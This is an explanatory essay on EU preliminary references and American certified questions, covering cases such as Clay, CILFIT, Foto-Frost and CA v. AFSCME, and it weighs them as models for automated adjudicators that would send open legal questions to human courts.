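# Preliminary references and certified questions as models for machines that refer open legal questions to human courts

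## What a preliminary reference and a certified question are

A preliminary reference is a question about European Union law that a national court sends to the Court of Justice of the European Union, pausing its own case until it gets an answer. A certified question is the American counterpart, in which a court, usually a federal one, asks a state's highest court about an unsettled point of that state's law. In both procedures, the court that replies (the answering court) states the law, and the court that asked (the referring court) then decides the case. The European procedure is governed by Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), and the American one by state statutes and court rules.

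Courts built these procedures for each other, to handle cases where the law has no answer yet and the decider lacks the authority to make one. Anyone who wants software to decide legal claims faces the same problem.

### Open questions and automated judging

An automated adjudicator is a software system that decides individual legal claims without a human judge deciding each one. Writers disagree about whether any exist. Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, opened with a press report that an Estonian team was designing one for claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. According to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), Estonia's justice ministry describes its work as relieving courts of administrative burdens and supporting judges, and no country has yet replaced human judges with AI. But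 Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, writes of the first automated adjudicators in many courts around the world. The disagreement is probably partly about definition. Chinese courts have software that drafts decisions in simple cases, and whether it replaces a judge depends on what the judge does with the draft.

If such a system works well, it can find the rule that earlier courts applied and apply it again, because it has learned from past decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares precedent in law with training data in AI, since both use the past to guide the next decision. It also discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that a court has to balance competing interests when rules and precedents do not decide a case. Striking that balance is a choice, so somebody entitled to make that choice must answer an open question, meaning a point of law that decides a case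 and that no authoritative court has settled.

A language model will answer an open legal question as readily as any other, and may even give the answer that the highest court would have given, but its answer does not settle the question because no court has to follow it. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, separates this issue from accuracy and transparency, which he counts among the "easy" problems. His hard problem is whether the output of a machine that reproduced legal reasoning perfectly should count as law in the full sense.

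Crootof worries that rules acquire a new kind of permanence once programmers translate them into code. She calls this technological–legal lock-in. The common law (law that judges develop case by case) changes in small steps, first through analogies and later through revised rules. The judges change too, as they live through events, retire and are replaced. A program trained on past decisions does not pick up new attitudes unless somebody pays to retrain it. Bureaucratic inertia and lobbying can make the code as hard to change as a statute, and few people can see the code.

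Crootof argues that human supervisors will not catch the bad results when society has moved on and the rule has not, because supervisors look for outliers and the unfair result is then the ordinary one. She writes mainly about systems in which humans and AI judge together, but considers the danger at least as great where no human takes part. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) raise a similar concern that, while human judges update naturally, automated ones might stay unchanged through events that would move any human judge.

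These are predictions about how software ages inside institutions, and nobody has yet seen them come true in a court. They also concern outdated answers, a slightly different problem from questions with no answer. But the two problems soon overlap in practice. If an automated adjudicator guesses at an open question and repeats the guess in every later case, the guess becomes the rule for everyone whose case the system decides, though no court ever adopted it.

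Crootof wants designers to leave human judges room to weigh values and absorb new social norms. Re and Solow-Niederman consider dividing the work between human and AI adjudicators, but find that this brings its own challenges and put more hope in governments shaping the market for the technology. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues instead that a machine should have the job of judge if human evaluators, not knowing which opinions it wrote, find its opinions at least as persuasive as those of average human judges. Eventually that job would include developing the law. To keep the law from freezing, he would replace the AI judges every three years, with human evaluators choosing each successor. He grants that making new legal rules requires predicting their effects, which machines may never do well, but observes that humans do not do it very well either.

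Regular replacement would update a court's general outlook, but it would do much less for a claimant whose current case depends on an unsettled legal question, unless the machine already has the authority to settle that question for everyone. Volokh himself expects that AI judges would require constitutional change.

Kieffaber (2025), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, assumes away open legal questions. In his imagined republic of 2030, human legislators write the statutes, a state language model called Judge.AI applies them, and case law disappears. Citizens can type in what they plan to do and learn in advance how the machine would rule. Kieffaber aims this hypothetical at textualists, who hold that judges should go by the words of a statute, and he tells readers not to fight it. But anyone who means to build an adjudicator has to challenge his stipulation that the machine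 interprets words with perfect accuracy, because an open question is one on which competent readers of the same words disagree.

Referral would be a different remedy from any of these. The software would stop before deciding, send the open point to a human court, and apply the answer. There seems to be no detailed published proposal for this, and no working system. The case for it is an analogy with how courts refer questions to each other. Existing arrangements involve the human at a different stage. In the Estonian plan, as the press reported it, the human judge came in afterwards, on appeal. *The Agentic Referee*, in the Daily Journal, describes a new American Arbitration Association process in which AI prepares a draft award and a human arbitrator reviews it. A person therefore works on every case, including the great majority that raise no legal doubt.

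### One European case and one American case

In *A Constructive Dialogue*, Koen Lenaerts (2026) follows a Romanian dispute through the European procedure. He is the President of the Court of Justice, so he is hardly neutral about how well the procedure works, but he is a good guide to how it runs.

A man known in the records as RS lodged a criminal complaint against a prosecutor and two judges. He later brought an action before the Court of Appeal in Craiova, claiming that the proceedings had taken too long. The Craiova judges thought that, to rule on his claim, they had to examine whether a Romanian law setting up a special prosecution section for offences within the justice system was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice had dealt with the section in a judgment of May 2021. Three weeks later, Romania's Constitutional Court refused to give effect to that judgment. It held that once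 it had found the law constitutional, ordinary courts had no jurisdiction to examine its compatibility with EU law.

So the Craiova court faced two higher courts that contradicted each other. It stayed its case, as referring courts ordinarily do, and sent a question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. In substance, it asked whether a national court can, and must, set aside the case law of its own constitutional court to give EU law its full effect. The Court of Justice replied in February 2022 that a constitutional court may bind ordinary courts on the national constitution, but may not stop them from examining, alone or with the help of a reference, whether national legislation is compatible with EU law. Ordinary courts must also be able to set aside legislation that is incompatible. The Court of Justice did not rule on whether RS had waited too long, and the case returned to the Craiova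 court.

Lenaerts writes that a ruling on interpretation, like the one in RS, has authority in all other pending cases in any member state where the same provision applies. Any national court may ask for such a ruling. A court of last instance, whose decisions cannot be appealed under national law, must ask unless one of three exceptions, known as the CILFIT exceptions, applies.

In the United States, federal courts decide many disputes under state law, often because the parties come from different states. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), they have had to apply that law as the state's highest court declares it. If that court has never ruled on a question, federal judges can predict how it would rule (an "Erie guess") or, if the state allows it, send the court a certified question.

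*Clay v. Sun Insurance Office* made it respectable for federal courts to ask state courts about state law. Clay bought a policy in Illinois insuring his belongings, and later moved to Florida, where he suffered losses. He sued in a federal court there, but after the policy's twelve-month deadline for suing. A Florida statute made such short deadlines void. The federal appeals court held that applying the statute to a contract made in Illinois would violate the US Constitution, so Clay lost. In 1960 the US Supreme Court set that judgment aside because Florida law had not yet settled whether the statute applied to this policy or whether the policy covered losses of this kind. If the answer to either question was no, Clay would lose without any court having to decide the constitutional question.

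The appeals court then certified the two questions to the Florida Supreme Court, which answered both in Clay's favour in 1961. The federal judges accepted those answers on Florida law but still had to decide the constitutional question, and they again ruled against Clay. He won in 1964, when the case reached the US Supreme Court for the second time.

### Why neither is an appeal

In an appeal, the losing party asks a higher court to change a judgment it thinks is wrong, and the higher court can uphold or overturn that judgment. In a preliminary reference or a certified question, the judge asks another court a question before giving judgment, so the answering court has no ruling in front of it to reverse. This is true even when the referring court is an appeals court, as in *Clay*, where a trial had already taken place, because the referring court still asks before giving its own decision.

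The answering court also does not decide the facts. The referring court describes them, and the answering court says what the law is for a case of that description. The referring court decides who told the truth, how long the proceedings lasted and how much the claimant lost, and it gives the final judgment. Lenaerts calls the relationship a "dialogue between equals", which is generous given that one side's answer binds the other, but it does reflect how the courts divide the work. In the European procedure, the referring court judges whether it needs an answer to decide the case, subject to the Court of Justice's check on admissibility, and a higher national court cannot forbid it to ask.

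The difference matters for an automated adjudicator because a safeguard that relies on appeals works only if losers appeal, and people who lose a claim for a few hundred euros often do not. If no one appeals, the open question never reaches a human court, however many claims depend on it. A reference can be made without an aggrieved party, but the decider must be able to tell an open question from a settled one. That is difficult for software, and human courts do not always manage it.

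### Origins

The European procedure dates from the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community. Article 177 of the treaty established the procedure and, after two renumberings, is now Article 267. Six countries had agreed on common rules that their own courts would apply, and without a common interpreter those courts could soon have read the rules in six different ways. A Dutch court sent the first reference, and the Court of Justice answered it in 1962.

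Florida's legislature passed the first American certification statute in 1945. It went unused until *Clay*, when the US Supreme Court pointed to it and commended the legislature for its "rare foresight". Other states took notice. In 1967 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model legislation for the states, published a Uniform Certification of Questions of Law Act. It revised the act in 1995, partly to let states choose to accept questions from tribal, Canadian and Mexican courts.

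### The flight-claims example

The figures in this example are invented because no automated adjudicator of this kind supplies real ones. The example is a system that decides 200,000 claims a year for compensation after delayed flights. Of these, 196,000 depend on facts and settled law, such as how late the aircraft arrived and how far it flew. The remaining 4,000, or 2 percent, each depend on one of 25 open legal questions. One question affects 2,000 claims a year, and the other 24 affect the remaining 2,000, about 83 each.

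The setting is less arbitrary than the numbers, because preliminary references created much of this law. The EU's 2004 regulation on air passengers' rights set fixed compensation for cancelled flights but did not clearly extend it to delayed ones. German and Austrian courts asked whether it applied to delays, and in *Sturgeon* (2009) the Court of Justice answered that passengers who arrive three or more hours late can also claim it. An automated adjudicator that had only the text and earlier refusals might well have kept refusing claims for delays.

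Suppose the invented system answers its largest open question itself and wrongly decides against the passengers. It would repeat that error in 2,000 claims a year. If many human judges heard those claims, their judgments would probably conflict, and conflict is one of the ways lawyers and higher courts notice that a point is open. The system's judgments would all agree, so that sign would be missing. At €250 a claim, the lowest of the regulation's standard sums, the passengers would lose €500,000 a year.

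If the system could refer the question instead, those 2,000 would become held claims, which wait undecided until the answer arrives, and one answer would resolve all of them. Each of the other 24 questions would take the answering court a comparable amount of work but resolve only about 83 claims. All 25 would be a heavy load from a single source. Lenaerts counts 397 references from Romanian courts between 2007 and 2025, or about 21 a year for the whole country.

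## Who is allowed to refer a question, and whether a machine could

The invented flight-claims system could not send any of its 25 open questions to Luxembourg unless it counted as a court. Article 267 lets only a "court or tribunal of a Member State" refer questions, so the airline, the passenger and the transport ministry cannot do so either. In the United States, each state lists the bodies that may certify a question to its highest court, and it can add to that list. Delaware added a federal agency in 2007, which is probably the closest thing to a precedent for an automated adjudicator.

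### The European test

The treaty does not define "court or tribunal", so the Court of Justice has worked out the meaning case by case. Lenaerts lists the factors the Court considers: whether the body has a basis in law, is permanent, has compulsory jurisdiction, uses an adversarial procedure (both sides take part), applies rules of law, and is independent. EU law alone governs the classification, so a member state cannot make its software a court for this purpose just by calling it one in a statute.

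No ruling seems to have applied these factors to an automated adjudicator, so its status can only be judged by analogy. Legal basis and permanence should be easy to satisfy. A parliament can create a claims tribunal by statute and have software decide its cases. The software would change, but only the institution has to last, as a court does when its judges are replaced. A claims portal that an airline sets up in its terms and conditions would fail on both factors, because it has no basis in statute and the airline can close it at will.

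A body's jurisdiction can be compulsory even if people may take their complaints elsewhere. In *NV Construct* (2023), which Lenaerts discusses, a Romanian council for public procurement disputes made the reference, although anyone with a complaint could have gone to an ordinary court instead. The Court of Justice accepted the reference because the council's jurisdiction did not depend on the parties' agreement and its rulings bound them. Software that decides passengers' claims could therefore meet this factor even if passengers were free to choose a human judge. If the software could act only when airline and passenger both agreed to it, this factor would count against it.

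Software can easily pass the passenger's claim to the airline, collect the reply and let each side comment on the other's evidence. It is harder to say whether that amounts to a hearing if neither side can tell which of its arguments made a difference. Gentile's *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power* (2026) argues that AI cannot fully solve the courts' problems of efficiency and public acceptance, partly because judicial power requires meaningful participation and a real chance to contest decisions. The Court of Justice has asked for less, holding in *Dorsch Consult* (1997) that the requirement of an adversarial procedure is not absolute.

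Whether the system applies rules of law depends on the type of software. A program that encodes the regulation's thresholds for delay and distance does. A model trained on old files to predict which claims succeed may reach the same results without applying any rule, much as an experienced court clerk can forecast verdicts. It could write out reasons afterwards, but they might not describe how it reached the result. If the Court looked only at what the statute obliged the body to do, such a model might still count as applying rules of law.

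Independence would be the hardest factor for a machine to satisfy. Lenaerts divides it into an external side, protection from outside pressure, and an internal side, impartiality between the parties and no interest in the result beyond the strict application of the law. Even a panel of a national supreme court can fail on this factor. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a panel of Poland's Supreme Court was not a court or tribunal, because of the conditions under which its judges had been appointed.

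In *NV Construct* the Court examined each of the Romanian council's safeguards. The council's statute described it as an independent tribunal. The Prime Minister appointed members from the successful candidates in an open competition, on a proposal from the council's president. Only an internal disciplinary committee could find misconduct, and administrative courts could review a removal from office. Members also had to avoid conflicting roles, much as Romanian judges do.

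Threats and bribes do not work on software in the ordinary way, but they may work on the people who choose, train and update it. Equivalent safeguards would have to cover those people, through an open competition to supply the model, fixed grounds for replacing it, a record of every change, and court review of any change that a party finds suspicious. Volokh's plan to replace AI judges every three years might be acceptable, since a fixed term is compatible with independence. Independence would rule out letting a ministry retrain the model whenever it disliked the rulings, or letting an airline run the system that decides claims against it.

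Lenaerts's six factors omit a requirement that would exclude many real systems. The body must settle the dispute as a judge would, as a third party. In *Corbiau* (1993) the Court rejected a reference from Luxembourg's director of taxes, who was ruling on a complaint about his own department. A welfare agency that used software to decide claims against itself would have the same problem.

None of the factors mentions a human being, presumably because the Court had no reason to mention one when it developed them. Read literally, they could allow a well-protected system set up by statute to qualify. Lenaerts's account of their purpose suggests otherwise. He ties independence to the duty of member states to provide effective legal protection, and he thinks the dialogue can succeed only if the other party is also committed to the rule of law. It is unclear what that commitment would be in software.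 The Court would probably refuse a reference from a machine with no human judge behind it, but the only way to find out is to send one, and the held claims would have to wait for the answer.

### Private arbitration

Businesses can adopt AI arbitration without waiting for legislation, and the American Arbitration Association already has a process in which AI drafts the award. In Europe, a commercial arbitrator, human or not, cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice, which decided this in *Nordsee* (1982). German shipping companies had agreed to share European aid for building fishing vessels, and the arbitrator who heard their dispute wanted to know whether European law allowed the arrangement. The Court accepted that his work resembled a court's, because he had to apply the law and his award would bind the parties. But it held that his link to the state was too weak to make him a court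 of a member state. The parties had been free to choose between arbitration and the ordinary courts, and the German authorities had no part in that choice and no automatic role in the proceedings.

*Eco Swiss* (1999) dealt with a consequence of that ruling. Arbitrators in the Netherlands had ordered Benetton to pay damages for ending a watch licence early. Nobody argued that the licence might break European competition law until Benetton did so when asking the Dutch courts to annul the award. The Court of Justice reasoned that arbitrators cannot refer questions, so the national courts that review their awards must be able to examine such questions and refer them if necessary. Where national law lets a court annul an award for breach of public policy, the court must treat the ban on anti-competitive agreements as part of that policy. The Court also accepted that review of awards should be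 limited and annulment exceptional.

Questions from private AI arbitration would therefore normally reach the Court of Justice in Luxembourg only through a lawsuit, usually after the award, and passengers with small claims would rarely sue. Even if somebody does, the court hearing the case may not examine an open question that is not a matter of public policy.

Some arbitral tribunals can refer questions to the Court. In *Merck Canada* (2014), the Court accepted a reference from a Portuguese arbitral tribunal because national law required certain patent disputes over generic medicines to go there. A state could make an automated system compulsory in the same way, but it would also have to show that the system was independent.

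### Software that chooses the judge

The Court of Justice received a related question in *Rowicz*, a case about the software that assigns cases to judges in Poland. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Sprawa sędzi Anety Łazarskiej i sądowego totolotka pod lupą Trybunału Sprawiedliwości UE*, the software redistributed 100 cases by lot among seventeen judges after the judge who had been handling them moved to another division of a Warsaw court. Judge Aneta Łazarska received 56 of the cases, when an even split would have given her about six. She complained to the court's president, who rejected her complaint, and then asked the Court of Justice whether the bench in the reassigned proceedings was still an independent and impartial tribunal established by law.

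The Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie (Poland)* (2025) lists her doubts about both the people involved and the machine: the court's governing body had released the previous judge without legal grounds, the Minister for Justice had developed the software, nobody outside could inspect the source code, and the judge had no remedy.

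Advocate General Dean Spielmann, whose advisory opinion did not bind the Court, was more concerned about human discretion than about automated allocation. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, he objected to rules that let a court's governing body take cases from a judge without criteria or reasons, even if the judge agrees. He accepted random allocation with no human involvement, provided that safeguards prevent arbitrary use and outside interference. Rzeczpospolita adds that he did not insist on disclosure of the source code, because he thought it enough to publish the algorithm and the reports of the draws.

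The Court gave its judgment on 15 October 2026. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), it held that the bench counted as an independent and impartial tribunal, even though the judge could not challenge the reallocation. It also said that the software should run on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and interference. The ruling concerns a case in which the previous judge had asked to give up the work, which Spielmann had thought made no difference.

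So software can make a consequential decision inside a court without the court losing its status. That falls far short of what an automated adjudicator would need. A random draw only chooses the judge, and a person still decides the case. EU Law Radar doubts that a random number generator is AI at all. Spielmann regarded the minister's powers over the Polish system as general and organisational, a description that would not fit a minister who controlled the software that decided claims. Outsiders can also check a lottery fairly well from published rules and draw reports, but such documents would reveal much less about why a trained model produced one reading of a regulation rather than another.

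### The AI Act

Łazarska's court also relied on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if it has a similar use in alternative dispute resolution. Providers of these systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work, build in automatic logs, and design them so that people can oversee them. These duties were originally due in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to judicial AI.

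Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, is the most important passage for an automated adjudicator. It states that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity", as quoted by EU Law Radar. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, and the Act's list of prohibited practices does not include automated judging. The high-risk category covers AI that *assists* judicial authorities, which is an awkward description of a system that decides alone. Still, the Court of Justice could cite recital 61 as a reason to refuse a machine's reference.

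### American lists and the Delaware exception

American courts rarely have to decide what counts as a court for this purpose, because state provisions name who may refer a question. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed 54 authorising statutes, and only a few let agencies refer questions. The statutes also differ on which courts may do so. Florida accepts questions only from the US Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts, so a federal trial judge in Miami has to predict how the state's highest court would rule (an "Erie guess"). The uniform act of 1995 allows questions from any federal court.

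Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and federal rules about shareholders sometimes depend on the state's company law. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2008), in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan*, explains that a 2007 amendment to Delaware's constitution allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, to certify questions to the state's Supreme Court. The SEC first did so in 2008.

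The pension plan of AFSCME, a public employees' union, held shares in the software company CA. It wanted shareholders to vote on a bylaw that would require CA to reimburse the reasonable costs of anyone who ran candidates for fewer than half the seats on the board and got at least one elected. CA wanted to leave the proposal out of the papers it sent to shareholders before the annual meeting. SEC rules let a company do this if the proposal is not a proper subject for shareholders under state law, or if it would make the company break the law.

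The SEC's staff rejected some of CA's other objections itself, according to the law firm Cooley's *In no-action context, SEC asks Delaware Supreme Court to address state law*. On state law, each side produced an opinion from Delaware lawyers, and the opinions contradicted each other, according to Open Casebook's *CA INC. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan*, a teaching edition of the case. The SEC certified the state-law issue to the Delaware Supreme Court on 27 June, according to its *Response of the Office of Chief Counsel* (2008).

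The Delaware Supreme Court accepted the questions in *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan* (2008) on 1 July. Its order recorded the undisputed facts, made CA the appellant and the pension plan the appellee, and gave their lawyers six days to file briefs. The court answered on 17 July, about when CA meant to file its papers. It agreed that the bylaw was a proper subject for shareholders, but found that the bylaw would make CA break state law because it would sometimes stop the directors from fully carrying out their duties to the company.

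The SEC was in much the same position as an automated adjudicator would be. The facts were agreed, it had many similar requests to handle each year, and it faced a legal question that competent people disagreed on and that it had no authority to settle. It dealt with the rest of the file itself and referred only that question. Delaware had amended its constitution to let the SEC refer questions, so it did not have to decide whether the SEC was a court.

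But the SEC is run by human commissioners, who are accountable for the decision to refer a question. *CA v. AFSCME* is a precedent for referral by a body that is not a court, but not for referral by a machine. The Delaware judges also heard from lawyers on both sides, whereas in a dispute over a €250 flight claim, only the airline might be able to afford a lawyer.

### Who would sign

The most direct design is for the machine to refer questions in its own name. No human could then hold back an awkward question, and the machine could refer a question the same day it found it. In the EU, either the Court of Justice would have to accept the machine as a court or the member states would have to amend the treaty. In the United States, each state would have to add the system to its list of bodies that may certify questions, and some might have to amend their constitutions, as Delaware did. If a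 question was careless, the court that received it would also have nobody to hold responsible.

A supervising human judge could sign the reference instead. European law already allows this if the case is actually before the judge and she decides for herself that she needs an answer. If she signed whatever the software produced, she would not be making that decision, and the Court could reasonably treat the reference as the machine's. So for each open question, the judge would have to take over one claim, confirm that the question is open, write a reference that meets the Court's requirements, and decide the claim once the Court answers. In the invented flight-claims system, that means 25 claims a year out of 200,000, which a small team could manage.

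The weak point is how the question gets to the judge. The California judge Karin Schwartz has proposed, in the Daily Journal, an "agentic referee" for disputes over what evidence the parties must hand over. With both sides' consent, AI would propose a ruling, and a judge would decide afresh whatever either side objected to. The judge could then notice an open question, but only after an objection. Schwartz limits the scheme to parties who have lawyers and are roughly equal in capacity, because others could not scrutinise the draft properly. Most airline passengers do not meet those conditions, so in their claims the software would have to refer open questions to the judge without waiting for an objection.

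The claim could also leave the system and go to an ordinary court, which would then refer the question. This needs no new rule about who may refer, and it is the only one of these designs that a private arbitration service in Europe could use, though the service's contracts would have to let it suspend a claim and move it to court. Each question would cost more, because somebody has to pay the court fees and the passenger's lawyer, and the claim would have to wait in the court's queue before the reference is written. The human judge might also decline to refer the question and answer it herself. If she sits in a lower court, her answer would decide only that claim, and the question would remain open for the others.

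In the United States, a small claim under state law would normally go to a state court, since federal courts hear such disputes between citizens of different states only when more than $75,000 is at stake. Some states let their lower courts certify questions to a higher court. In other states, the question could reach the highest court only on appeal, so the service would need to fund a test case all the way there.

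## When an EU court must refer

Article 267 sets two rules for when a national court refers a question of EU law, and any referral rule for software would have to borrow from them. When a court considers an answer necessary to decide the case, it *may* refer the question if the parties can still appeal its decision, and it *must* refer the question if it is a court of last instance.

The difference reflects how far a mistake can spread. A higher court can correct a lower court that misreads EU law, but if a supreme court misreads it, the courts below will usually follow, and the country can end up with settled case law that conflicts with EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union repeated in *Remling* (2026) that the duty exists chiefly to prevent this.

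A court is one of last instance if its decision in the particular case can't be appealed, so even a very junior judge can have the duty to refer. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), a Milan lawyer disputed an electricity bill of less than 2,000 lire, which was too small for an appeal under Italian law. The Court of Justice therefore treated the local judge as a court of last instance. The same rule would apply to small flight claims in any country that doesn't allow appeals below a certain amount.

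In *Lyckeskog* (2002) the prosecution accused a man of trying to bring 500 kilograms of rice from Norway into Sweden without paying customs duty. The Swedish appeal court was unsure whether it had to refer, because the Supreme Court would hear a further appeal only if it first gave permission. The Court of Justice answered that the appeal court was free to refer or not, because the parties could still ask for that permission. The obligation to refer fell on the Supreme Court, which had to consider it when deciding on permission or later.

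The parties cannot force a reference under either rule. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), the Court repeated that Article 267 is not a remedy for litigants. The judge may disagree with a party's claim that the case raises a question of EU law, and may also raise a question that neither party noticed.

### When the EU act itself may be invalid

A lower court can usually choose whether to refer, but it must do so when it thinks that an EU act is invalid. The rule comes from *Foto-Frost* (1987). German customs let a dealer in photographic goods import East German binoculars duty-free, then later asked for the duty. The European Commission decided that the German authorities could not waive the debt. A finance court in Hamburg doubted that this decision was lawful and asked whether it could set it aside itself.

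The Court of Justice held that a national court may examine an EU act and find it valid, but only the Court of Justice may declare it invalid. If national courts had that power, the same act could be void in Hamburg and binding in Lyon. The Court also pointed out that the EU institutions can defend their acts before it and that it can ask them for information. It then examined the Commission decision that the Hamburg court had doubted and declared it invalid.

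Two airline associations challenged the validity of the flight regulation before the High Court in London, which referred the question to the Court of Justice. In 2006 the Court of Justice upheld the regulation. It also explained that *Foto-Frost* requires even a court whose decisions can be appealed to refer if it finds an argument for invalidity well founded.

Since *Zuckerfabrik* (1991), national courts may, in urgent cases and under strict conditions, suspend a national measure based on an EU act they doubt is valid while the Court of Justice considers the question. They must refer the question even if the act seems obviously invalid. In *Gaston Schul* (2005), a Dutch court of last instance had to apply a rule on sugar imports after the Court of Justice had declared a comparable rule on poultry invalid. The Dutch court still had to refer the question, and the Court of Justice found the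 sugar rule invalid as well.

### The wool case

The duty to refer questions of interpretation has three exceptions, which come from the Court of Justice's *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982). Italian textile firms had paid a health inspection levy of 700 lire per quintal (100 kilograms) of imported wool and said they owed only 70. On appeal they added that a 1968 European regulation on the market in certain agricultural products had made the levy inapplicable. The health ministry replied that the regulation could not cover wool, because wool was not on the treaty's list of agricultural products. It thought this was so obvious that the Italian court did not need to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

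Italy's Court of Cassation, a court of last instance, asked whether the treaty allowed it to consider if there was reasonable doubt before it referred a question. The textile firms wanted a duty to refer even when the meaning looked clear. They argued that European legislation was technical, that national judges did not always have all the sources, and that supreme courts with discretion might use it to hold back integration. The Italian government thought it absurd to forbid a court to interpret a law it had to apply. The Commission would have let courts decide for themselves when the answer was "obvious to any lawyer with a modicum of experience".

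The Court of Justice accepted that some questions need no reference, but asked for much more than the Commission's moderately experienced lawyer.

### Irrelevant questions

A court of last instance need not refer a question if no answer could change the result of the case. Suppose a passenger's flight arrived two hours late, and the airline blames a strike. It may be unclear whether that kind of strike excuses an airline from paying compensation. But under the Court's case law, passengers get compensation for delay only if they arrive at least three hours late, so this passenger gets none either way.

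The national court decides whether a question is relevant. A question is relevant if at least one possible answer would change the judgment, even if the question will probably make no difference.

### Questions the Court has already answered

The second *CILFIT* exception, known as acte éclairé, applies when the Court of Justice has already interpreted the point. It is older than *CILFIT* itself. In *Da Costa* (1963), a Dutch court asked questions materially identical to one that the Court had answered a few weeks earlier in *Van Gend en Loos*. The Court pointed the Dutch court to that judgment and said that an existing interpretation could deprive the duty to refer of its purpose.

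One such question is whether an ordinary engine fault excuses an airline for a late arrival. In *Wallentin-Hermann* (2008) the Court held that a technical problem excuses the airline only if it stems from an event that is not inherent in running an airline and is beyond the airline's actual control. A court of last instance can apply that ruling without referring the question again.

The earlier case need not match exactly. Settled case law is enough if it resolves the point, whatever kind of proceedings produced it. This makes the exception more useful but easier to abuse, since a court can state a new point so generally that it looks already settled.

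Courts may still refer a question that the Court of Justice has already answered. After *Sturgeon* extended compensation to long flight delays, several airlines refused to accept the ruling, and courts in Cologne and London asked the Court about it again. The Court confirmed *Sturgeon* in *Nelson* (2012), but it could have changed its mind, which is one reason it lets courts ask again.

### Obvious answers

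The remaining exception is acte clair, where the answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. It matters most when the Court of Justice has never ruled on the point. If someone flew from Tokyo to Sydney with an Australian airline and claimed under the EU regulation, a court could refuse the claim without making a reference, because the regulation applies only to flights from EU airports and to flights into the EU on EU airlines.

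Most disputed points are less simple. Under the 1982 judgment, even judges who have no doubt about the answer must, before deciding not to refer, be sure that it would be just as obvious to judges in every other member state and to the Court of Justice. In judging this, they must allow for several peculiarities of EU law.

*Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita*, a case note, quotes the judgment's explanation that the language versions of EU legislation are all equally authentic, so interpreting a provision involves comparing them. A provision may be clear in Italian but ambiguous in Danish, and the Italian text has no priority.

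Even when the language versions agree, EU law uses terms of its own, so a judge cannot assume that "worker" or "contract" in a regulation means what it means in national law. She must also read each provision in its context and in light of EU law as a whole, EU law's objectives and its state of development when the provision applies.

The wool case shows that an "obvious" answer can take some working out. After the 1982 judgment, the Court of Cassation also referred the question about wool. The treaty's list included a residual heading for animal products not specified elsewhere, and wool comes from an animal. In an advisory opinion reproduced by the legal database lagen.nu, the Advocate General reasoned that the regulation could cover no more than the identical heading in the treaty. In 1984 the Court of Justice ruled that the regulation did not cover wool, which meant the ministry had been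 right.

### Bobek's criticism

If judges took the 1982 test literally, they could hardly ever use it. Advocate General Nils Wahl remarked in 2015 that, on a rigid reading, a true acte clair would be about as easy to find as a unicorn. The Community had seven official languages when the Court wrote the test, and the EU now has 24. No national supreme court has judges who can compare 24 versions of a directive, let alone know how judges in the 26 other countries would read it.

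Advocate General Michal Bobek made the fullest case against the test in April 2021, in his opinion in *Consorzio Italian Management*. According to VATupdate's *AG Bobek's opinion on the duty of national courts of last instance* (2021), he dealt only with the duty to refer. He considered the CILFIT criteria unworkable because courts could not compare the language versions and nobody could verify a judge's belief about what foreign judges would find obvious. He also thought the test did not suit the duty's purpose of keeping case law uniform across the EU, because the test depends on whether one court feels doubt in one case rather than on what courts actually decide.

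Bobek proposed replacing the CILFIT test. A court of last instance would have to refer a question if it was a general one about interpreting EU law, the law allowed more than one reasonable interpretation, and the Court of Justice's existing case law did not supply the answer. He would have excluded questions about applying a rule to particular facts, so the Court would have received fewer questions about, say, which customs heading covers a particular garment.

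Outsiders could check much of his test by looking for competing interpretations in judgments and legal writing, whereas they could not check what a judge was thinking. Its weakness is that interpretation is hard to separate from application. In the wool case, the textile firms had already argued that doubts about applying European law are mostly doubts about what it means, and the dispute over wool would be hard to classify. A supreme court that wanted to avoid referring a question to Luxembourg could call it a question of application.

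### What *Consorzio* changed

The Court of Justice did not adopt Bobek's proposal. The case came from a dispute over the price of a contract to clean Italian railway stations. After the Court answered a first reference from Italy's Council of State in 2018, the contractors asked the Council to refer more questions. *CJEU Case C-561/19 / Judgment*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency, reports that an earlier reference in the same case does not by itself release a court from the duty to refer. If a question of EU law remains and none of the exceptions applies, the court must refer again.

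The Court restated all three exceptions but made acte clair easier to use. The 1982 judgment referred to the courts of the other member states, while the new one required the point to be equally obvious to the other courts *of last instance* and to the Court of Justice. LexisPSL's *Preliminary references and the right of courts of last resort* (2021) notes that judges do not have to examine every language version. They must take account of the differences they know about, particularly those that a party has pointed out and the court has verified.

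The judges may also decide that a point is clear even though another reading is possible. In *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), a press release on the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the mere possibility of several interpretations does not create reasonable doubt. This is sensible, because suggesting other readings is part of a lawyer's job. But the judges must still decide which readings are plausible.

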